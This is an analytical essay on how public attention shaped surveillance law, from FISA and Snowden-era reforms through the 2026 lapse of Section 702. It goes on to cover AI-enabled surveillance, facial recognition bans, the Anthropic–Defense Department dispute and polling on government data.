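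The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) generally required the government to show probable cause that a target was a foreign power or its agent. The Act also created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to hear the government's applications and a second court to review refusals, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. Congress had already set up permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. All four bodies still exist, which fits Downs's prediction.

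However, it is hard to tell from this case what a short burst of attention can do, because Watergate had already made the abuse of government power a leading political issue and worry about privacy rose over most of the decade.

The Act's protection also had gaps. According to the House Intelligence Committee (2023), Congress drafted it to exclude foreigners outside the United States. By 2008 many foreign targets were using American internet providers, which the committee gives as a reason for adding Section 702. Another reason was the next major disclosure after those of the 1970s, which revealed in December 2005 that the government had been monitoring communications without warrants under George W. Bush. Congress eventually responded by authorising much of this kind of collection under new rules, creating an exception to the warrant requirement that the 1970s disclosures had produced.

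### The USA Freedom Act

Snowden's first disclosure nearly changed the law immediately. In July 2013, seven weeks after the Guardian's story, an amendment to stop the NSA's bulk collection of phone records failed in the House of Representatives by 205 votes to 217. Legislators were still acting on the issue after most of the public had stopped looking it up.

Reformers needed almost two more years to change the law. The House passed a reform bill in May 2014, but that November the Senate's version received 58 votes, two short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The reform might have ended there if nothing else had forced a decision.

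The first source of pressure was a lawsuit that relied on a leaked document. Such documents can remain useful as evidence for years, even when few people are still reading about them. In February 2013, before Snowden's leaks, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Snowden's documents removed that obstacle for the phone-records programme, because the Guardian published the order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' records, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a Verizon customer. The ACLU sued within days, and on May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act had never authorised bulk collection.

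The approaching expiry of Section 215 on June 1, 2015 added to the pressure, because senators who preferred the existing programme could no longer preserve it by blocking reform. They tried to renew the power unchanged but failed. It lapsed briefly before the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 votes to 32 on June 2. President Obama signed the Act the same day.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed court approval to obtain those connected to a particular number or other search term. The Act also required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for publication, and let the court hear from independent advisers. It did not end collection under Section 702. The NSA later abandoned the phone-records system that replaced bulk collection, and Congress let the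 legal authority for it expire in March 2020.

Public attention contributed most at the start, when it helped to produce bills, official reviews and a close vote. The court ruling and the deadline better explain why Congress acted in June 2015, since nothing suggests that public interest had returned to its 2013 level. But without the disclosures, the deadline would probably have led to another routine renewal, as in 2011, when few people knew how the government was using Section 215.

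### The General Data Protection Regulation

In Europe, the disclosures affected an existing bill, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data. The European Commission had proposed it in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, and American technology companies lobbied heavily to weaken the text.

Agustín Rossi's *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) argues that the leaks stopped this lobbying from succeeding. In *The MNC-Coalition Paradox* (2019), Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman explain why the companies lost influence. While few people were following the bill, foreign companies could add money and expertise to a business coalition. Once the disclosures had drawn public attention to the issue, association with American technology companies became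 a liability.

The history of one clause supports this account. A leaked draft from 2011 would have restricted companies' freedom to hand Europeans' data to foreign authorities, but the Commission removed the restriction before publishing its proposal. After the disclosures, the Parliament restored a version of it, and a weaker one survives in the final law. The Commission had also proposed a maximum fine of 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Parliament voted for 5 per cent, and the final law set it at 4 per cent.

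The Parliament approved its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, but negotiations with national governments lasted until December 2015. Two 2014 rulings by the EU's highest court also strengthened the case for strict rules. One struck down a law requiring telecom companies to store customers' records, and the other held that people could ask search engines to remove some results about them. A study of one bill cannot show what would have happened without Snowden, so the evidence does not establish that he "saved" the regulation, although the clause's return is hard to explain without him.

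The regulation does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of the member states, so anger at intelligence agencies helped to produce strict rules mainly for companies and ordinary public bodies. Those rules can limit surveillance indirectly, because an agency cannot obtain records that a company never kept. The EU had no comparable bill on spying that the disclosures could have strengthened.

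### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

The Snowden documents showed that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was intercepting internet traffic in bulk from undersea cables. The government relied on broad provisions in older laws, which gave readers little idea of what the agencies were doing.

Campaign groups challenged the practices before a special tribunal. Official reviews in 2015, including one by the lawyer David Anderson, recommended replacing the old laws with a single clearer one. That November, while presenting a draft bill, the government admitted that it had also been collecting phone records in bulk under a 1984 telecommunications law. The original disclosures led to more because the government could hardly defend its powers in court or in Parliament without describing them.

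Parliament also faced a deadline. The temporary law it had rushed through in 2014 to keep telecom companies storing customers' records after the EU court's ruling was due to expire at the end of 2016. The Conservatives also won a majority in May 2015, so they no longer needed the Liberal Democrats, the coalition partners who had blocked an earlier plan to extend the storage of internet records.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 openly authorised bulk interception, bulk hacking and the collection of large sets of personal data. It added a power to make internet companies keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer connects to. Its new safeguards included the "double lock", which requires a judicial commissioner to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has signed them.

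People who wanted less surveillance could reasonably call this a defeat, while those who mainly objected to secret powers could call it a partial success. By the time Parliament debated the bill, attacks in Britain and France had shifted much of the public discussion towards terrorism. Attention to secret monitoring had made the old legal position hard to defend, but did not determine what replaced it.

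### How a sunset clause works

Expiry dates mattered in both the American and British cases. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Critics of a surveillance law normally need a majority to change it, but as a sunset approaches, its supporters need a majority to keep it. A small group of legislators can then win concessions even when hardly anyone else is following the issue.

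Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, argues the opposite in *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not “Place Our National Security In Peril”*. It says that supporters of surveillance powers use each deadline to frighten Congress into renewing the powers and postponing reform, and lists deadlines in 2012, 2015, 2019, 2024 and 2026. But the 2015 deadline, which applied to Section 215, helped produce the USA Freedom Act. A deadline can help either side, depending on which one Congress thinks will be blamed if the power expires.

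For most of Section 702's history, its supporters had the advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress created the power in 2008 with an automatic repeal date. Congress renewed it in 2012 and comfortably renewed it again in January 2018, when President Trump signed a six-year extension. The second renewal came less than five years after Snowden's first disclosure, even though Section 702 was the most important surveillance power in his documents. The 2018 law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations unrelated to national security, but most searches for Americans' information still needed no warrant.

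The next renewal was harder. Congress could not agree on reforms by the end of 2023 and used that year's defence bill to extend Section 702 to April 19, 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). By then the public had learned of hundreds of thousands of improper searches. An amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' information failed in the House in a 212–212 tie (Connecticut Public, 2026). Congress then renewed Section 702 for only two years.

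The 2024 law made 56 changes in response to criticism of the programme, according to CyberScoop, and wrote the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into statute. It also gave the government more power. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the law let officials compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' information in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The law took effect only in April 2024, so it cannot explain any reduction before then. The intelligence agencies' annual report described the 2025 increase as slight, though it was 34 per cent. Goitein warned that the FBI had failed to record all its searches.

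### The votes of 2026

There was little sign of public pressure before the next deadline, in April 2026. Marquis (2025), in *Mum’s the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, observed that even Washington was almost silent about renewal six months before the deadline. Brookings wrote that most Americans did not discuss surveillance law at dinner, and that it had probably last been a mainstream topic at the time of the Snowden disclosures. Protesters did confront Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, in his Connecticut district that spring, but politicians there usually heard more about the economy.

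The sunset still forced Congress to vote repeatedly.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Renew unchanged for 18 months | Blocked in the House |
| April 29 | Renew for three years with some changes | Passed the House, 235–191 |
| April 30 | Second short extension, to June 12 | Passed the House, 261–111, and became law |
| June 5 | Begin Senate debate on a long-term renewal | Failed, 47–52 |
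| June 11 | Another short extension, unchanged | Failed in the House, 198–218 |

In April, 20 House Republicans joined nearly all Democrats to block the 18-month renewal (Roll Call). Many of the Republican opponents wanted a warrant requirement. The deadline also gave Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of the programme, some leverage over the short extension that followed. POGO, a government watchdog group, reports that he secured a formal request to declassify a March surveillance court opinion, which reportedly described improper searches by the FBI, CIA and NSA. The administration missed the 15-day deadline for declassifying it.

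At the start of June, a compromise seemed possible. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) describes hopes that both leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, would support a three-year extension. On June 2, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats objected that Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred some of the president's perceived enemies to prosecutors for alleged mortgage fraud. The Senate vote failed three days later, with seven Republicans also opposed.

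Only seven House Democrats voted to extend Section 702 on June 11, 2026, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). In 2024, 147 Democrats had voted to renew it. The power expired at the end of June 12, for the first time since Congress created it (EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

### Why collection continued

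Collection continued after the statute expired because the surveillance court's yearly approval remained in force. The court approves a certification that sets out the government's procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information. The government can then direct companies to provide communications. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported that the court had given its latest approval in March.

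Congress planned for the 2008 law's expiry by providing that existing orders and directives "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of each order or directive. The Brennan Center calculates that this allows collection until March 17, 2027. The Biden administration prepared the same fallback in 2024 by getting the court's approval before the April deadline, which the ACLU condemned as bypassing Congress.

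Several legislators doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Himes said that no court had tested the theory. Warner said providers had told Congress in 2024 that certification alone would not be enough because they needed the law's protection from lawsuits (The Washington Times, 2026). But the Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rules expressly preserve this protection. The surveillance court can also order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Michigan Public (2026) reports a possible fine of $250,000 a day.

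A precedent also supports continued collection. Section 702 replaced a temporary law that expired in early 2008, and the surveillance court ruled that year that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry. The wording at issue was similar to that of the current transition rules. The legal case therefore looks strong, though no public ruling has applied the precedent to the 2026 lapse.

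Without a new law, from March 2027 the 1978 Act would generally require the government to get a separate court order for each target whose communications it wanted to collect from American providers. It had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, far too many for individual applications. In June two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

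The continued collection made it easier for Congress to do nothing. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by mid-July legislators had turned to other priorities, including a budget bill, despite their earlier warnings. Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Republican, described the programme as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Legislators' attention had faded within about a month, much as public attention did in 2013, and again the monitoring had not stopped. This time the programme's supporters were the ones who lost their sense of urgency.

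### Party conflict or concern about surveillance?

Republican leaders blamed the Democrats for the lapse, and the Senate Republican Leader's *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA* accused them of using a temporary appointment as an excuse. But there is good evidence that the appointment was decisive. Warner had been close to a deal before it, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said Trump had to reverse the choice before negotiations could resume. Had Trump chosen someone with more experience, Congress would probably have renewed the power in some form.

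The election bill is a weaker explanation for the lapse. Trump announced on June 17 that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, which would change voting rules. That was five days after the power expired, so his demand could not have caused the lapse, though it may have delayed the power's restoration.

Party conflict is also only part of the explanation. Republicans had defeated longer extensions in April, before Trump chose Pulte, so Section 702 was in force only through short extensions in June. If the seven Republican senators had voted the other way, the motion on June 5 would have had a majority of 54 to 45, though a disputed bill usually needs 60 votes to get through the Senate. Himes had predicted in November 2025 that Democrats would be less willing to support renewal (The Record's *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier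 lift' next time*, 2025). In April, CQ-Roll Call (2026) reported that some Democrats who had voted for the 2024 law now opposed an unchanged extension because they thought the administration had violated Americans' privacy and weakened oversight.

Distrust of Pulte was also partly a concern about surveillance. Democrats feared that he could use the programme against Americans, and Himes compared the appointment to giving a machine gun to a five-year-old. The House Democratic Leadership (2026) objected to him and also demanded privacy reforms. Still, some of this concern depended on which party held power. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, moved in the opposite direction to the Democrats. He had supported a warrant requirement and opposed the 2024 renewal, but in 2026 he said that the law's 56 reforms had made a huge difference (Holland & Knight, 2026). His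 position may have changed because of the reforms or because a Republican was in the White House.

None of this shows that wider public concern caused the lapse. Legislators with long-held views on privacy blocked renewal, along with Democrats, who distrusted the president. The sunset clause gave them the opportunity. If Section 702 had been permanent, Democrats could have objected to Pulte just as strongly without any effect on the law.

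### The defence bill

In the November midterm elections the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which gave supporters of Section 702 a reason to act before the new members arrived. Himes, who expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said that a renewal early in 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Opponents would then have to accept the surveillance power or vote against the whole defence bill.

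Pulte had led the intelligence office only briefly, and some Democratic support was returning. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Himes and Warner wanted a renewal before the session ended. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA also wrote to Congress to ask for renewal, warning that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad.

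Wyden opposed renewing Section 702 without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them. On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. They wanted Congress to require a court order for searches of Americans' communications and to stop the government from buying personal information from data brokers. The defence bill's own passage was uncertain, because the Senate had failed to advance its version in July (Legis1).

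Section 702 was still lapsed at the beginning of December 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, reported that the House and Senate had not agreed by November 18 on whether to include it in the final defence bill. If Congress leaves it out, the next deadline will be in March, when the court's certification expires, and Democrats will control the committees that write the new law.

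## Will attention to AI-enabled surveillance last?

Broad attention to AI-enabled surveillance will probably come in bursts, as attention to earlier kinds of surveillance did, because AI often extends monitoring without giving people anything new to notice. Worry is likely to last longer. In early 2026 most Americans told pollsters they distrusted AI and the government's handling of their data, though few polls asked about the two together. American cities began banning facial recognition in 2019, and most of the best-known bans outlasted the interest that produced them. But some governments relaxed their rules within a few years, and police sometimes found ways around them.

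### New searches of old records

Surveillance used to grow mainly when agencies added cameras, wiretaps or officers to watch screens. With AI, it can also grow when software identifies, links or assesses people using material an agency already holds.

Suppose a city has 500 street cameras and keeps their footage for 30 days. At any time it holds 360,000 hours of video, which would take one person more than 120 years to watch at eight hours a day. So officers look at an hour or two from the cameras nearest a crime, and nobody watches the rest.

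The city then buys face-search software, though a resident walking past the cameras would see no difference. The software finds every face in the footage and turns each one into a list of numbers describing its features. When an officer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face too and returns the stored faces with the most similar numbers, along with the time and place of each. Within minutes the officer may have a record of somebody's movements over a month, including days before the city bought the software.

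The software can also connect people to places they never visited. If each camera records ten faces an hour, the system would store 3.6 million images. At a hypothetical false match rate of one in 100,000, each search would return about 36 images of the wrong people.

*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), reports that American police had wrongly arrested at least 12 people after facial recognition misidentified them. Such arrests give the public a victim to identify with, as the stalking cases did in the backlash against Flock's number-plate cameras. But a correct match may attract no attention, even if the officer had no good reason to search.

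The same change affects records that the government buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. According to the ACLU and CDT, other military customers received data from a company whose code ran inside a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Even when such data comes without names, AI can identify a phone's owner by connecting the phone's movements with other records. The groups say AI can process in moments data that would once have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months.

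This kind of expansion may also avoid the legal steps that could bring it to public notice. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for some data held by communications providers, but it does not cover purchases from data brokers. An agency can therefore buy records, and later find new uses for them, without asking a court.

The ACLU and CDT were arguing for a position, and some of their evidence is about plans rather than practice. They claim that intelligence agencies are pursuing AI at every stage of their work, but their source is a 2021 commission report, which can't show what the agencies do now. They have firmer evidence that the Border Patrol uses software to spot "suspicious" driving patterns and flag vehicles for agents to stop and search. The drivers may never learn that software flagged their cars.

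### Informers and algorithms

Even when people know about digital monitoring, they may object to it less than to a human spy. Xu argues in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that people are sensitive to signs of another person's presence, which digital surveillance lacks.

In March 2019 Xu tested this idea on 539 students at two Chinese universities. They read a story in which their university moved them to a worse dormitory and refused to refund the difference in price, and students were discussing a complaint to the Ministry of Education. One group then read that the university was using informers, a second that it was monitoring students digitally, and a third that it did not know who was taking part.

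The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading about the monitoring. The table compares each kind of surveillance with no surveillance.

| Measure | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | −1.4 | Fall not significant |
| Own willingness to protest (1–4) | Fall not significant | −0.28 |
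| Share of other students expected to protest | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance did less damage than informers to trust and to the university's standing, but it discouraged protest at least as much. Students' own willingness to protest fell clearly only under digital surveillance, although informers also had a significant effect in an alternative analysis. Xu suggests this is because the protest was an online complaint, which students could hide from informers more easily than from software.

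The two stories differed in more than who was watching. The one about informers mentioned betrayal and trading other people's secrets for personal gain, which would damage trust among students even if they didn't object to being observed. The experiment therefore compares software with a friend who informs on you, rather than with an unseen analyst, the more relevant alternative for an agency like the NSA.

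Xu also used a national survey that happened to be under way in August 2015, when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the authorities sharply increased online monitoring and censorship. Internet users interviewed afterwards had less confidence that they could criticise or petition the government, but they trusted other people about as much as before. Approval of the government also fell in the first two weeks, which Xu attributes to the disaster itself. The disaster could also have reduced confidence in petitions, but confidence fell more in provinces with more surveillance capacity, as would be expected if monitoring was the cause.

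American experiments seem to show the opposite. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) found that people resisted monitoring by algorithms more than monitoring by humans. In one experiment, 157 students thought up ideas for a theme park over a video call, believing that either a research assistant or an AI system was monitoring them. After three minutes, the observer told them they were not producing enough ideas. When asked later for feedback on the study, 31 per cent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 per cent of the research assistant group. The AI group also had fewer ideas in a second task, an average of 6.1 against 8.4.

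In that experiment, the research assistant spoke to the students and then left, while the "AI Technology Feed" stayed on the call and sent a written message. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a further experiment with 117 people. The gap in criticism shrank but did not disappear. Seven of the 60 people in the AI group complained, compared with none of the 57 in the other group. Politeness may explain some of the remaining gap, since it is ruder to complain to researchers about their colleague than about their software. People may also have fewer ideas when they feel nervous or distracted, so having fewer ideas is doubtful evidence of resistance.

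In their largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the monitoring was meant to judge their performance, those monitored by an algorithm felt they had less autonomy and were slightly more inclined to quit, though the difference in wanting to quit could be due to chance. When the monitoring was meant to give them feedback to help them develop, neither difference appeared. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had already found that employees accepted tracking more readily when they thought only technology was doing it. They proposed that people mind tracking less when they experience it as information rather than control.

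Differences in setting can therefore explain much of the conflict in the evidence. People may prefer software to an informer because software can't betray a friendship or carry gossip. But they may prefer a human supervisor to software when somebody is about to judge them, because they expect a person to understand the context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, likewise consider the loss of context a key reason for workers' reactions to algorithms.

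Awareness probably matters as well. Participants in both sets of experiments were told about the monitoring, which often doesn't happen in ordinary life. The American students had just received a critical message from what they took to be an AI system, whereas someone whose phone records an agency has analysed receives no message. If the reaction depends on feeling judged, it may never occur in people who do not know that software is judging them. An experiment could test this by varying both who does the monitoring and how often participants are reminded of it.

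Together, these results suggest that governments could expand AI-enabled surveillance quietly for a long time and then face strong resistance when its judgements become obvious, for example when an algorithm stops people's benefits or sends police to the wrong house. The evidence from students and imaginary workplaces is too limited to predict how long that resistance would last.

### Facial recognition bans since 2019

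Facial recognition has faced local opposition in the United States for longer than any other AI-enabled surveillance. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban the police and other city departments from using it. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. The protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020 brought more attention to policing. Boston passed its ban that June, just as a wrongful arrest in Detroit became the first from a false face match to be widely reported.

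More than a dozen cities had passed bans by early 2021. Then some governments began to relax their rules.

| Date | Place | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco | Banned use by city departments |
| June 2020 | Boston | Banned use by city departments |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | Banned city use, and private use in places open to the public |
| December 2020 | New Orleans | Banned police use |
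| July 2022 | New Orleans | Allowed police to use it when investigating violent crimes |
| July 2022 | Virginia | Replaced a year-old near-ban on local police use with rules permitting it |
| January 2023 | California | Three-year ban on its use with police body cameras expired |

New Orleans changed its policy while murders were rising. This fits the pattern Downs described, in which a new problem displaces an old one, although the council still debated facial recognition in public and kept some restrictions on it. California's ban ended through a sunset clause. Such clauses have helped critics of surveillance when they applied to surveillance powers, but this one applied to a restriction, so supporters of the ban needed a new majority to keep it.

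Bans also failed in less visible ways. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, another city with a ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run face searches for them. The following year it revealed that New Orleans police had for about two years been receiving automatic alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned the faces of passers-by for wanted people. The city's 2022 rules allowed searches for particular suspects in violent crimes, not continuous scanning.

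The bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland were still law in 2025. Repealing any of them would have been major news, so they probably remained in force at the end of 2026, though this is an inference rather than a full count. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened the city's approval rules for other police technology without repealing its ban on facial recognition. City bans also do not bind federal agents, including the immigration officers who in 2025 began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from their faces.

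Most of the best-known bans outlasted the attention of 2019 and 2020, as Downs's theory would predict, but police sometimes used the technology despite a ban. These violations became public only because reporters obtained records or found people willing to talk.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 a contract dispute brought AI and domestic surveillance into national politics. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

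In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that no supplier could have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

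Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. By March 3 Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit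 Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On November 20 Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Lin's order says the department is free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many others had never raised such concerns. The department could therefore do the same work with a different model even if Anthropic won completely.

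The department held that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should set the limits. The democratic argument for this is that voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. The weakness of "all lawful uses" as a safeguard is that the law permits a great deal. For example, the government interprets the law as letting it buy location data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

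Anthropic's restriction would also have been a weak safeguard by itself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so the public would have had even less chance than Anthropic of noticing a breach.

How long the public stayed interested is unknown. Nobody appears to have published a daily or weekly record of searches about the dispute like the one Preibusch compiled for the Snowden disclosures. Searches for "Anthropic" would be a poor measure because they also reflect interest in the company's products and stock-market listing. A better test would compare searches for "mass surveillance" and the names of the people involved with searches for the same terms in the weeks before February 24.

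The court cases kept producing news for nine months, but the reports from October and November came from specialist legal publications, and coverage does not show how many people were reading. The dispute also revealed less about surveillance than Snowden's documents had, because it concerned what the government might do with Claude in future and did not expose a programme already collecting people's records. The conflict between a president and a well-known company may have attracted much of the interest, just as Snowden's flight did in 2013.

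### Polls on AI and polls on government data

Most recent polls about AI cover the technology in general. In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71 per cent of adults said greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3 per cent expected it to become more secure. They could have been thinking of hackers or chatbot companies rather than the government. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but someone worried about jobs or faked videos could give that answer without having thought about surveillance.

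In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey from February and March, 37 per cent of respondents trusted the US government at least somewhat to use technology responsibly, compared with 42 per cent for intelligence agencies and 54 per cent for law enforcement. A question about AI used by "the government" may therefore produce more opposition than one about AI used by the police, even if both describe the same software.

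A CDT survey of 1,008 adults, published on March 31, 2026, asked more narrowly about government data. The report is titled *Common Concern*, according to Free Government Information's *New CDT report highlighting the importance of data privacy for federally-held data* (2026). Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026) reports that 74 per cent were worried about the privacy and security of the personal data the government holds. Seventy-three per cent thought it likely that the government could use their data to "track and monitor anyone they want to", and 68 per cent were concerned about data sharing with law enforcement.

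StateScoop's *Majority of Americans want stronger oversight of government data-sharing* reports that worry was high across political parties, places and ethnic groups, though somewhat higher among older people and communities of colour. More than 80 per cent considered legal protection for personal data important, but fewer than half said they were familiar with their rights. Forty-four per cent said they would not sign up for benefits they were entitled to if unsure how the government would use their information. That would be a serious chilling effect, but people often do not do what they tell pollsters they would, especially when they need the money.

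CDT campaigns on privacy and supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in these results. Its survey also came out during a prominent conflict over the Trump administration's demands for states' voter rolls, driver's licence records and benefit records. CDT's Elizabeth Laird said that people had tended to feel their information was already out there and they could do nothing about it, but that this conflict was different because it could affect their lives. A single survey can't show whether people had become less resigned.

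The CDT questions did not isolate AI either. Two other polls came closer to the Anthropic dispute. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War*, a release from Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, reported that majorities of voters opposed forcing AI companies to give the Defense Department access for military and surveillance purposes, including 53 per cent who opposed it for military operations. In mid-June, days after Section 702 lapsed, YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) found that 62 per cent thought technology companies had a greater obligation to protect customers' data than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, while 20 per cent thought the reverse.

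All these results measure opinion or concern, not attention or salience. To show whether the worry lasts, a pollster would have to repeat a question about government use of AI at regular intervals, including periods with little news coverage of the subject.

### Attention without a scandal

If public interest is bound to come and go, governments can instead make officials return to the subject on a schedule. They have tried four main ways of doing this: public registers of the AI surveillance systems they use, votes before agencies buy new ones, regular reports, and independent audits.

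Public registers of the algorithms governments use give outsiders a place to start investigating. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Compliance elsewhere has been uneven. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that it held only 33 records by January 2025. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories of their AI uses had omitted information or made errors. Registers usually exempt intelligence and military systems, so they reveal little about the most secret surveillance.

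**Required votes** make elected officials decide on surveillance technology before money is spent on it, and they give opponents a date to organise around. Oakland, Seattle and other cities require this kind of council approval. The procedure can also become a burden. San Diego adopted such a law in 2022 and narrowed it in 2024, after officials struggled to review the hundreds of tools they already used.

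AI makes these laws harder to apply because a supplier can add features such as face search to existing cameras through a software update, which may leave the city with no purchase to vote on. Oakland's law addresses this by also requiring approval when a department wants to use existing technology in a new way, but that works only if the department recognises the update as a new use and reports it.

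**Regular reports** can satisfy a law while giving the public little information. New York City has required its police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology since 2020. Two years later, the city's inspector general for the police found that the policies were too general for proper oversight. The department had largely complied with the wording of the law, but the public still couldn't tell how it used many of the tools.

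**Independent auditors** can check what agencies do as well as what they publish, so the public can learn about problems without a leak. In 2020 California's state auditor examined four police agencies that used number-plate readers and found that none had fully complied with a law in force since 2016. The Los Angeles police had no policy specifically for their readers.

An audit doesn't have to examine every search. If 1 per cent of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor must still recognise an improper search, which is hard if officers can type "investigation" as the reason for every search. Requiring a case number would let the auditor compare each search with a real investigation.

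Critics object, with good evidence, that people ignore routine notices. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 74 per cent skipped its privacy policy. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. StateScoop reports that almost 80 per cent of respondents to the CDT survey supported more transparency about how agencies use data, but people who support such notices may not read them.

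Notices might even make people less concerned. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) recommends clearer monitoring rules partly because they could make electronic monitoring seem to replace human monitoring rather than add to it. An agency could similarly use a well-written register entry to reassure people about a system they would otherwise question. That is reasonable if the entry is accurate and the system deserves their trust, but the entry would then do little to keep people interested.

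The objection is weaker if registers and reports are meant for the few people who will use them. In a city of 500,000, a notice that one person in a thousand reads would have 500 readers. Fourteen speakers helped end a number-plate camera contract in Davidson County, North Carolina. The ACLU and CDT cited the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses in their court filing, alongside newspaper investigations. Hardly anyone outside the field would have read that inventory, but the lawyers who did could use it as evidence.

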